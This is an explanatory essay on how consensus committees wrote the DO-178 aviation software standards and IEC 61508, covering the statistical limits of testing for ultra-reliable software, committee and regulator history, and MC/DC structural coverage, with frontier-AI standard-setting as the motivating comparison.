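# How Consensus Committees Produced Demanding Software Assurance Requirements: DO-178C, IEC 61508 and the Comparison with Frontier AI

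## Software assurance, functional safety and the question these standards raise

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are standards for computer systems whose failure can injure or kill people. DO-178C covers the software in civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers the electrical and electronic systems, often containing software, that keep chemical plants, machinery, railway signals and similar equipment from causing harm. Committees with many industry members wrote both standards, and complying with either takes a lot of work.

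DO-178C and IEC 61508 both belong to the field of software assurance, the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that software meets its requirements. Much of the evidence concerns how a team worked, such as plans, written requirements, review records and tests that can be traced to a requirement. Part of the reason for requiring so much evidence is mathematical, though the quantity can look absurd to a programmer from an ordinary software company.

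### The documents and their publishers

RTCA, a US nonprofit that began as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, publishes DO-178C under the title *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C, and the two bodies run joint drafting committees. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* dates the first version to 1981 and the current one to 2011.

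A developer who follows DO-178C has to show that the project achieved a list of objectives. The length of the list depends on the software level, which reflects how serious a failure would be. At level A, a failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and at level E a failure has no effect on safety. No authority approves the software by itself. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

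IEC 61508 comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide organisation of national committees. Its seven parts include one on hardware, one on software and one on definitions. The first parts appeared in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. IEC voting on Part 1 of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

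IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot is an example of functional safety. Thicker insulation protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't have to take any action that could fail.

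The guide's other example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Operators lift the cover to clean the blade. The hazard analysis tells the designer what the safety function has to do: once the cover has risen 5 mm, cut the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second. A separate risk assessment, which looks at how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover, tells the designer how dependable that function has to be. In the example the answer is SIL 2. A safety integrity level, or SIL, is IEC 61508's grade for how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 (least demanding) to 4 (most demanding), and each step up cuts the tolerable rate of dangerous failure tenfold. (How designers derive the level from the risk is a subject of its own.)

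Both documents are consensus standards. A committee of interested parties agrees on the text and must deal with sustained objections before approval. In the foreword to the definitions volume of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), IEC describes its technical decisions as expressing, as nearly as possible, an international consensus. Any national committee with an interest in a subject may take part in the drafting. Neither IEC nor RTCA can order a company to do anything. IEC offers its publications as recommendations and does not itself attest that any product conforms to them.

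### Random and systematic failures

Engineers in this field sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a worn contact or a burnt-out component. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* describes such failures by a failure rate, which is roughly constant during a component's useful life. Engineers can estimate that rate by running many copies of the component and counting the failures.

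A systematic failure comes from a mistake. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate. Replacing the failed unit with a new one does not fix the problem, because the new one contains the same mistake and will fail when the same trigger recurs.

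Hardware suffers from both. Software has only systematic failures, because nothing in a program wears out. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center put the point bluntly. In Butler and Finelli (1993), *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they note that software faults are there from the first day, so that a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. (The specification may be wrong too, and that is also a systematic fault.)

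Software can have a failure rate because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. Some faults are triggered very rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

The usual engineering defence against unreliable parts is to install several and let them vote. This works for hardware because units with separate power supplies and shielding break down more or less independently, but identical copies of a program all fail together. Researchers have therefore tried having separate teams write different programs to the same specification. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions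 failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the experimenters rejected the independence assumption at the 99% confidence level. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that causes one team's program to fail is probably a hard input, so the next team's program is more likely to fail on it too. Diverse versions still helped in such experiments, but much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

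### The arithmetic of testing

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this target is fairly modest. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance over a 30-year life of at least one such failure from just one of the many systems on board. The 10% figure implies some 3,500 flying hours per aircraft per year.

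Suppose a developer wants to support that figure by testing alone. If a program fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it survives T hours without failure is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁹, the tester needs a run so long that a program with exactly that rate would survive it only 1% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours.

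A year has 8,760 hours, so the test would take a little over 525,000 years on one unit. Repeating the calculation for easier targets shows roughly where testing stops being practical.

| Failure rate to support (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5 years |
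| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

These cases assume that nothing fails during the test. A single failure raises the last requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. If the programmers then fix the fault, they have a different program, and the repair may have introduced a worse one.

Butler and Finelli reach figures of the same order by another method. They take a slightly harder target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculate that a tester should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours to see one failure. That is 1,141,550 years with one unit, or 114 years with ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combine prior belief with observed evidence. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a billion hours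 without failure, the chance of another billion is therefore only 50%.

Extrapolating from how fast reliability improves as programmers remove bugs does not avoid impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to real data from a small program and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the model predicted an acceptable failure rate. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster computers are more promising, since a simulator can run far more hours of operation than real-time testing. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this has eased the purely statistical problem. There is still doubt about whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks each output is trustworthy, since it has to be extraordinarily accurate when the target is one error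 in a billion hours.

### Evidence about development

DO-178 acknowledged the problem. The 1985 version, DO-178A, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors because its committee had examined ways to estimate that probability and did not trust the results enough to certify an aircraft on them. The FAA's 10⁻⁹ figure likewise excluded software faults. Aviation certification instead required evidence of how developers had specified, written, reviewed and tested the code. Testing remained essential but was not sufficient on its own.

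IEC's committee kept the numbers and handled the gap differently. For a single safety-related system, it allowed no claim better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per demand if the system acts only occasionally, or 10⁻⁹ per hour if it acts continuously. The introduction to the 2010 text concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a developer who has met all the requirements treat the target figure as achieved, which is a convenient convention not based on measurement.

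Nobody has shown that good development practice delivers a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has succeeded n times out of n, again starting from no prior opinion, puts the chance of success next time at (n+1)/(n+2). Twenty ultra-reliable products in a row would therefore leave about a 1 in 22 chance that the next one falls short, even if we could be sure that the first twenty were ultra-reliable. In 1993 they summarised aviation's position by saying that, since nobody can prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". By 2011 they reported that some readers had called this a caricature, and that others were citing the same mathematics to defend DO-178B, arguing that nobody can fault a standard for omitting an impossible proof. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree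 on what following the practices recommended for a given SIL shows about the finished system.

Another response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidance under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. This is the more cautious approach where it is possible, but a fly-by-wire aircraft has fewer places to put a separate system.

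No test can settle whether software is good enough, which matters for the politics of the standards as well as the engineering. Somebody has to decide how much review, independence and testing is enough, and IEC acknowledges that its requirements against systematic faults rest on experience and judgement from industry. Companies that would have to pay for the work held many of the seats on the committees that made those judgements.

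### Two readings

Such companies agreed to demanding requirements, although one would expect them to settle on something cheap. Why they did so now also interests some people who hope that similar committees could write demanding rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

On one reading, the two standards show that industry committees can write demanding rules. The engineers on the committees understood the hazards better than any outside official could, and their employers had their own reasons to want a common and credible bar. RTCA and IEC had no power to compel anybody, yet they produced strict documents. If this is right, strict standards depend mainly on expertise and a fair procedure, and another industry might repeat the result.

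On the other reading, these standards show what committees do when a regulator can reject their work. An aircraft maker cannot sell an airliner without a certificate. The FAA's advisory circular recognising DO-178C, *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the equivalent document from the European Union's aviation safety agency, states that an applicant who chooses another means must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get the agency's approval. A committee working under those conditions knows that a weak standard will be useless to its own members, because the authority can decline to recognise it. Without that authority, the same people might write a much less demanding one.

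The readings can both be partly true, but IEC 61508 is a better test of them than DO-178. A licensing authority has been closely involved with DO-178, which makes it hard to separate the committee's own rigour from the regulator's. IEC 61508 was issued to many industries at once, some with strict regulators and some with hardly any, so its history gives more evidence of what a committee's text can achieve without a regulator behind it. Timing is also evidence. If a committee wrote a demanding clause before any authority required it, that favours the first reading, while the second is favoured if industry accepted the clause only after an authority insisted.

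## How joint American and European committees wrote DO-178 and its revisions

Aircraft systems began to use software in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade regulators still had no agreed way to judge whether it was fit to fly. Watrous (2005), who was president of RTCA, recalled in *Software Specs* that regulators needed guidance that industry would accept. RTCA set up Special Committee 145 (SC-145) in May 1980 to write it. Regulators' needs therefore shaped DO-178 from the start, but the first version required little, and demanding requirements came only with the third.

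### The first two versions

EUROCAE's Working Group 12 (WG-12) was slightly ahead, with its own document, ED-35, ready for publication in October 1980. According to the history at the back of DO-178B, RTCA's *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), EUROCAE held ED-35 back and worked with RTCA on a common text. The two organisations have issued every version since as a pair, so a manufacturer selling in both America and Europe can follow one set of rules.

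Sources disagree about when DO-178 came out. RTCA's current web page gives 1981, but the history in DO-178B gives January 1982. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, also use 1982. The later date is better because it comes from the standard itself, which specifies the month.

SC-145 produced a set of good practices that applicants (the companies seeking approval) and authorities could use as a basis for discussion. Elliott (2011), in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, gives a Boeing engineer's view of the series. He says the first text required applicants to meet its intent but gave them no specific objectives or guidance on how to succeed. It sorted systems into three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) and linked the checking of software to American and European regulations. People soon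 agreed that it needed revision because it did not cover the software development process or make clear which documents an authority would want to see.

Early in 1983 RTCA's executive committee decided to revise DO-178 in the light of experience with certifying real aircraft and engines, and gave the job to SC-152. DO-178A followed in 1985, with identical technical content in EUROCAE's ED-12A. It was much stricter. By Elliott's account it set rigorous requirements for the development process and its documentation, including a record of how the process had gone. (RTCA's history names no members of either early committee.)

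Certification under the stricter rules did not go smoothly. Many companies were putting software into avionics, an aircraft's onboard electronics, for the first time and did not know how to satisfy DO-178A. Authorities in different regions also applied it differently. Elliott reports that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities disagreed so much. He does not name or count these projects, but RTCA's history supports the general picture, since it lists differing interpretations of crucial passages as a reason for the next revision. A company could presumably do a lot of work in good faith and learn very late that it had produced the wrong evidence.

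### DO-178B and its tables of objectives

In early 1989 the FAA formally asked RTCA for a new committee. Manufacturers and authorities around the world were by then using DO-178A or ED-12A as their main guide for deciding whether equipment containing software was acceptable, but software technology had advanced in ways SC-152 had not foreseen. RTCA first put the request to a small group from the FAA, the airlines' trade association, the business aviation association, the pilots' union and ARINC, an aviation communications company. The group reviewed experience with DO-178A and agreed it needed revising, and RTCA set up SC-167 that autumn.

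The new committee's terms of reference called for "suitably rigorous techniques" and listed eleven areas to examine, including whether the existing software levels, and the amount of analysis and testing required at each, were adequate. The revised criteria also had to let an applicant demonstrate compliance objectively, which directly addressed the disputes over DO-178A. EUROCAE revived WG-12, and the two organisations formed five joint working groups, including one on software development and one on verification.

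RTCA's published membership list has about 270 names. Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the American side, with Michael DeWalt of the FAA as secretary. A regulator, Daniel Hawkes of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, chaired the European side, with Jean-Michel Nogué of the French aircraft maker Aerospatiale as secretary. Most members worked for makers of aircraft, engines or avionics, but the FAA had the largest single group, with 25 people compared with about 18 each from Boeing and Honeywell. Another eleven came from the civil aviation authorities of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada. The list also includes a few academics, a pilots' union and one airline, but no group representing passengers.

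The members also included some of the researchers who had studied the limits of testing and of diverse software. Bev Littlewood and Nancy Leveson are both on the membership list, and George Finelli of NASA helped to lead the verification group. The committee therefore almost certainly knew of the calculations showing that testing alone cannot establish that software is very reliable.

DO-178B appeared in December 1992. RTCA describes it as a complete rewrite produced "through a consensus process", and the document's opening pages include a dictionary definition of consensus. The committee replaced the three tiers with levels A to E. For each process in a project, such as planning, coding or verification, it set objectives, described ways of meeting them and specified the records an applicant needed to show they had been met. Tables at the back show which levels each objective applies to and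 where it requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author of the work has to check it.

In their 2010 paper *DO-178C*, Brosgol and Comar, two engineers at the software tool company AdaCore, count the objectives at each level of DO-178B. The next table compares their totals with those in the tables of the DO-178C standard.

| Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Of these, with independence | Objectives in DO-178C |
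|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 25 | 71 |
| B | 65 | 14 | 69 |
| C | 57 | 2 | 62 |
| D | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Level A of DO-178B has only one more objective than level B, a demanding measure of test coverage called MC/DC. The bigger difference is that level A requires independent checking for eleven more objectives. The largest drop in the number of objectives comes between levels C and D. A level C team has to satisfy nine objectives on checking its design and six on checking its code and the integrated program. At level D, the numbers are one and zero.

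The totals are only a rough measure of the work, because an objective may take an afternoon of review or many months of testing, depending on what it is and how large the program is.

Companies probably agreed to a list like this partly because DO-178A had already made certification costs high and unpredictable. An applicant can plan and budget for 66 known objectives, but not for whatever an official might ask for. A list also limits officials' discretion, which industry continued to care about. Brosgol and Comar give reducing the need for subjective judgements by the designated engineering representatives who check compliance for the FAA as one of the reasons for later revising DO-178B.

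The FAA asked for the revision that produced DO-178B and sent more people than any company did. Four of the five organisations that reviewed its request came from the industry side, and they agreed that the old text was not working, so the FAA was not simply forcing strictness on unwilling companies. My best reading of the record is that the regulator started the work and that much of the support came from applicants' bad experiences.

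### The regulator's place in the room

The FAA also had a legal tie to these committees. The US government made RTCA a federal advisory committee in 1975, at first to the Federal Communications Commission, and moved the charter to the FAA a year later, according to RTCA's *Standards Development Organization* (2019). Such a committee advises the government under a statute that regulates its meetings and records. RTCA held this status when it published all four versions of DO-178.

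Under the FAA's *Charter for RTCA, Inc* (2016), which dates from the arrangement's later years, a designated federal officer called and adjourned meetings, approved their agendas and had to be present throughout. Meetings were open to the public, normally with at least 15 days' notice. The FAA contributed up to $1.1 million towards RTCA's operating costs in the charter's first year and up to $1.5 million in its second. It could end the charter if RTCA refused membership to a qualified applicant, so established companies could not shut out a qualified critic or competitor without risking the charter.

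Under the same charter, FAA staff sat on committees in small numbers, could not vote, and could not normally serve as chair. They seem to have been more involved around 1990, since FAA employees were among the leaders of two of SC-167's five working groups. Under either arrangement, the FAA's strongest power was that it did not have to accept a text as the committee wrote it. The charter describes RTCA's standards as material that government may use "with or without change".

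### Revising without raising the bar

By 2004 DO-178B was twelve years old, and both the FAA and EASA wanted a revision. That autumn RTCA invited American and European software experts to a three-day meeting, where the experts agreed that the text needed updating to cover newer ways of writing software. In December RTCA and EUROCAE approved a joint committee, SC-205 and WG-71. It first met in March 2005, and Watrous expected it to deliver DO-178C in 2008.

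This committee had a very different brief from SC-167's. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that the committee's sponsors thought DO-178B balanced effort and confidence appropriately, so they wanted it revised "without raising the bar". Pothon had helped to lead one of the subgroups, so this is an insider's account of the intention.

The committee's directives required changes to remain compatible with DO-178B and to meet a documented need with a defined assurance benefit. Members had to consider the economic impact of a change without compromising safety. Anyone who wanted to alter the number of software levels had to take a substantiated case to the governing body. An early directive also required members to minimise changes to the existing text, but after many procedural discussions they reworded it to allow whatever changes the current state of software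 development required.

Brosgol and Comar report that about 110 people took part regularly in 2009 and that some plenary meetings drew more than 200. Roughly half the participants came from the United States and half from Europe, with a few from Brazil and later China. Anyone could volunteer. The main groups were aircraft makers and their contractors, government agencies and certification specialists, and vendors of software tools (including AdaCore, Brosgol and Comar's employer). Barbara Lingberg represented the FAA and Jean-Luc Delamaide represented EASA. Both chairmen, Jim Krodel and Gérard Ladier, and five of the fourteen subgroup leaders had been members of the DO-178B committee.

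The plenary accepted text by vote and required "almost-unanimity". A small minority could therefore block a new requirement or the removal of an old one. Once a strict standard exists, this protection of the existing text may be the most important effect of consensus.

Some members wanted a fundamental change. In April 2005, Michael Holloway of NASA wrote to the committee's email forum that standards elsewhere were moving away from prescribed processes and towards goals. Under a goal-based standard, the developer argues that a particular system is safe and supplies supporting evidence. Holloway thought DO-178B's approach was increasingly hard to justify on technical grounds, and regretted that the terms of reference would preserve it. In August, Martyn Thomas of the British software company Praxis agreed. He argued that the link between how people develop a system and how it behaves is too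 weak to support confidence in its safety, and that certification should rest on mathematical reasoning about the delivered system.

The committee chose what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery", which meant correcting and clarifying the core text and covering new techniques in separate supplements. The main argument was that DO-178B worked, since no one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to level A. Supporters also pointed to mixed results from goal-based standards and to the change of mindset that developers and regulators would need. The safety record was a good reason for caution, but it could not show which of the 66 objectives had contributed to it.

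The committee was poorly placed to answer that question. Its terms of reference included writing down the rationale for each objective, and it planned to do so early, when the reasons could have helped settle arguments about the text. According to Pothon, the rationale came too late for that and ended up in a companion document, DO-248C. Members therefore debated changes to costly requirements without an agreed statement of what each was for. Holloway later returned to the problem with Graydon in *Explicate '78*. They reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and observed that the reasoning connecting its evidence to its conclusions was hard to discern.

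The number of objectives changed only slightly in DO-178C, rising by four or five at levels A to C and falling by two at level D. Some of the increase came from what Pothon calls hidden objectives, duties that DO-178B's text contained but its tables did not list. Listing a duty in a table makes it harder to overlook, but a careful applicant would already have been doing the work. Elliott complained that some table entries, such as MC/DC, were specific methods rather than objectives, which left an applicant no feasible alternative.

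Daniels (2011), in *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, compared this way of working with the one behind Defence Standard 00-55, a British military standard for safety-related software. He asked whether standards should reflect consensus or aspiration, and whether large teams with every point of view or small, coherent teams should write them. SC-205, a very clear example of the large consensus team, kept a strict text in place and had great difficulty agreeing on anything new.

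### The dispute over object-oriented software

The hardest case was object-oriented programming, which was already common outside aviation. In this style, programmers define classes, which bundle data with the operations that act on it. A subclass inherits the operations of its parent class and can replace some of them. *Object-Oriented Technology (OOT) in Civil Aviation Projects*, which Rierson wrote while at the FAA, noted that more avionics manufacturers were considering the style, although DO-178B predated its widespread use.

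Certification under DO-178B depends on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. In an object-oriented program, one function may be spread over many classes, and the program may select which version of an operation to use only at run time, so a reviewer can't always tell what a line of code will do by reading it.

NASA, Boeing, BF Goodrich and others worked on a handbook on object-oriented software from 2000 to 2005. SC-205's object-oriented subgroup expected to correct and expand it. By Elliott's account, this led to "substantial discord", and after two years of little progress the subgroup had become a problem for the committee. After a plenary in Vienna brought in new people, the subgroup abandoned the handbook and rebuilt its work on type theory, the branch of computer science that deals with which values and operations a program may use where. Three compiler specialists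 supplied much of the background.

The central idea came from the computer scientist Barbara Liskov, who proposed in 1987 that whatever is provable about objects of one type should also hold for objects of its subtypes. Elliott illustrates it with a speed controller. In the parent class, a call to increase the speed always leaves it above zero, and another operation relies on this when it divides distance by speed to calculate travel time. A programmer then writes an automatic controller as a subclass. It sets the speed in a new way, so the programmer leaves the old "adjust speed" operation empty. If another part of the program still calls the old operation, the speed stays at zero, and the travel-time calculation fails because it divides by zero.

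Brosgol and Comar quote a draft of the supplement that gave developers three ways to guard against such errors. They could prove mathematically that the subclass was a safe substitute, run all the parent's tests on every class that could replace it, or test every version of an operation that might run at each place the program called it. The third option, labelled pessimistic in the draft, could require a lot of testing. The other two let a team reuse earlier work, and Elliott counts a smaller testing burden among the supplement's benefits.

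The committee passed the supplement in Paris in October 2009, leaving its glossary and a set of frequently asked questions for later. It passed the questions in Marseille in June 2010, after members had turned most of that document into a discussion paper between meetings. A plenary at Long Beach in November 2010 was supposed to finish the project, but the supplement on model-based development still had problems, and some people were attacking the object-oriented one. Elliott calls them "revisionists", which suggests that he disagreed with them. The next plenary, planned for Stockholm in April 2011, did not take place. SC-205 completed its work that November, three years later than Watrous had expected. Elliott remarked that the meaning of consensus changes as an effort drags on.

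### The supplements and the rules for tools

SC-205 produced seven documents. Besides DO-178C, they included revisions of DO-248, which explains the standard, and DO-278, which covers software in ground-based systems such as air traffic management. The committee had meant to merge DO-278 into DO-178C, but RTCA and EUROCAE rejected the idea, partly because some industry representatives feared side effects on projects already under way.

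Three of the new documents were supplements: DO-331 for model-based development, DO-332 for object-oriented techniques and DO-333 for formal methods. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* gives their European numbers as ED-218, ED-217 and ED-216. A team using one of these techniques reads the core text together with the matching supplement, which adds, changes or removes objectives. The committee could in principle write more supplements later without revising DO-178C.

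Formal methods use mathematics to prove properties of a program. Under DO-333, a developer can use such a proof as evidence that code meets its detailed requirements if the method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. The developer must also show that the compiled program preserves the property, and must still test on the real hardware. The committee made proof an option within the old framework, which went some way towards Martyn Thomas's aim of putting it at the core of certification.

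The remaining new document, DO-330, deals with software tools. If a team relies on a tool to write code or find errors and does not check the result by hand, it needs evidence that the tool works. DO-178B had two categories: tools that could introduce an error and tools that could only miss one. DO-330 divides the second category according to how much a team relies on the tool. If a team at level A uses a proof tool to check source code, the tool needs the lightest of five grades of qualification. If the team also uses the proof to justify less testing, the tool moves up one grade and its makers have to document and verify more of it. Here the committee did make the requirements slightly stricter, for a practice that would save developers work elsewhere.

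### After the charter

RTCA's status as an advisory committee ended in 2018. Carey, in *RTCA Status As ‘Federal Advisory Committee’ To FAA Ends*, attributes the change to the Trump administration's review of such committees across government. FAA's *RTCA Charter* (2017) ran for six months, and a Federal Register notice, *RTCA Federal Advisory Committee* (2018), extended it by two more. A letter from RTCA published by sUAS News (2018) gives 29 May as the expiry date, and RTCA became an independent standards organisation the next day.

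The FAA lost its formal control over RTCA's meetings but was still represented at them. RTCA (2018) explained that its committees would no longer have a designated federal officer and that it would publish agendas on its own website instead of in the Federal Register. The FAA still intended to rely on RTCA's standards as a means of compliance. A year later, RTCA reported that it was voluntarily following the old rules on openness and that a "Government Authorized Representative" had replaced the federal officer.

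The FAA's representative now seems freer to act in one respect. Under the 2016 charter, FAA officials were nonvoting members. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) covers a March meeting of the body that approves RTCA's documents, at which the FAA's Bruce DeCleene moved one motion and seconded three others. The charter's end therefore did little to exclude the FAA, but it removed the legal guarantee that RTCA's meetings would stay open to everyone else.

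RTCA and EUROCAE have kept DO-178C as the core text since 2011. RTCA's current software committee, SC-240, is writing another supplement, DO-395, on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. A June 2026 status report from the FAA (2026) lists it as work in progress and links it to a planned advisory circular, AC 20-115E, which would replace the current circular recognising DO-178C. DO-178C is hard to apply to off-the-shelf software because it relies on evidence of how a team worked, which the buyer often doesn't have. RTCA had already asked SC-167 to look at this problem in 1989, and companies asked for better guidance again in 2004.

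The FAA's report gives no completion date for DO-395, and RTCA's recent forecasts have been optimistic. It expected to publish 27 technical documents of all kinds in 2025 but published 18. The June list doesn't include a DO-178D, although Elliott had heard "rumblings" about one in 2011, before DO-178C was finished.

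## Structural coverage: how DO-178B decides when code has been tested enough

DO-178B adds only one objective at level A, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Engineers have long argued about it, partly over its cost and partly because it is so specific. MC/DC comes at the end of a fixed order of work and makes little sense outside it.

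### Requirements first, code second

A team following DO-178B writes its tests from the requirements, runs them, and checks that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. It then measures how much of the code those tests exercised, a step called structural coverage analysis. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, stress that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing, and warn that even the phrase "MC/DC testing" can do harm.

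Software can pass the tests for every requirement and still contain unintended functions. The committee gave this reason for examining the code in a list of frequently asked questions that the tutorial reprints. Code that no requirement calls for may never run during requirements-based tests, but it could still do something dangerous in flight.

A gap in coverage can have several causes. The tests may have missed part of a requirement, in which case the team adds tests. The requirements may be incomplete because a programmer made a sensible decision that nobody wrote down, so the team writes the requirement and tests it. The code may also be dead, which means it serves no requirement and the team should usually remove it, or deactivated, which means the team kept it on purpose but it should not run in flight. Chilenski (2001), a Boeing engineer, wrote in *An Investigation of Three Forms of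 the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a study for the FAA, that undocumented design and coding decisions were the most common problem he had noticed. He thought coverage was mainly useful for exposing flaws in how a team works, and less useful for finding bugs.

It would be quicker to read the untested code and write a test that makes it run. DO-178A had required this sort of structural testing without defining what kind or how much, and DO-178B dropped it. Testers who take the expected result from the code tend to accept whatever the code does. They also cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

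### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

A decision is an expression in a program that comes out true or false, and its conditions are the simple true-or-false parts that make it up. Suppose software treats an aircraft as on the ground if the left and right wheel sensors both report weight (A and B) or if a maintenance switch is on (C). The decision, (A and B) or C, has three conditions. If it controls a single block of code with no "else" branch, the measures compare as follows.

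| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels that require it | Fewest tests for (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 2 |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition independently affects the outcome | A | 4 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

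One test is enough for statement coverage here, because the block runs when both sensors report weight and the switch is off. But that test would also pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". The tutorial quotes the testing expert Glenford Myers, who called statement coverage so weak that people generally considered it useless.

Decision coverage needs a second test in which the outcome is false. The team could keep the left sensor true and the switch off, and change only the right sensor. Both tests would then pass even if the programmer had left A or C out of the expression, because neither A nor C changes between the tests.

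MC/DC closes that hole with four tests. The letters in each test's name give the values of A, B and C in order.

| Test | Left sensor (A) | Right sensor (B) | Switch (C) | On the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. TTF, FTF and TFF are compulsory because A can make a difference only when B is true and C is false, and B only when A is true and C is false. The fourth test, TFT, could be replaced with FTT.

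In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for n separate conditions, while trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. Chilenski counted the conditions in about 20,000 logical expressions from five level A systems. About 81% had only one condition, so for them MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage. Fewer than 2% had more than five, but a few were very large. In an exercise in the tutorial, trying every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years. The minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

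### What the four tests can miss

Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes A and (B or C). All four tests in the table still pass. They still give full MC/DC, because the same pairs show the independent effect of each condition in the wrong expression. The aircraft would ignore its maintenance switch whenever the left sensor reported no weight. Using FTT as the fourth test would have caught this mistake but missed another misplacement of the brackets, B and (A or C).

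Chilenski models a logic error as code that computes the wrong true-or-false function. Three conditions allow 256 possible functions, of which 255 are wrong. Two tests rule out 192 of the wrong ones (75%), and four rule out 240 (94%). Any four different tests would rule out as many, but four chosen by MC/DC are certain to catch a missing condition, which is a more likely mistake than most of the 255.

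This is true only if the tests came from the requirement. If the programmer forgot the maintenance switch, the code contains only A and B, and three tests that don't involve the switch would give it full coverage.

The tutorial gives an example of coverage analysis exposing an error that the tests missed. The requirement is that A is true and exactly one of B and C is true, but the programmer types B where A should be. Four reasonable tests written from the requirement all pass. However, B is false in two of them, which makes the whole expression false regardless of the rest, so those two tests do not properly exercise the "exactly one" part. The analysis shows this gap, and an engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should find the wrong letter.

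Programmers write source code, but the computer runs the object code that a compiler makes from it. The tutorial cites an estimate by testing specialist Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement of some logic-heavy programs might reach 75% or less of the object code. At level A, a team can measure coverage on the source code, but it must separately verify any object code it cannot trace to a source statement.

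### Where MC/DC came from

The requirement's origins are less clear than its content. According to a legend recounted by Hayhurst and colleagues, some people wanted level A teams to test every combination of conditions, which is impractical for long expressions, and MC/DC was the compromise. It kept many of the benefits of testing every combination, but the number of tests grew only in proportion to the number of conditions.

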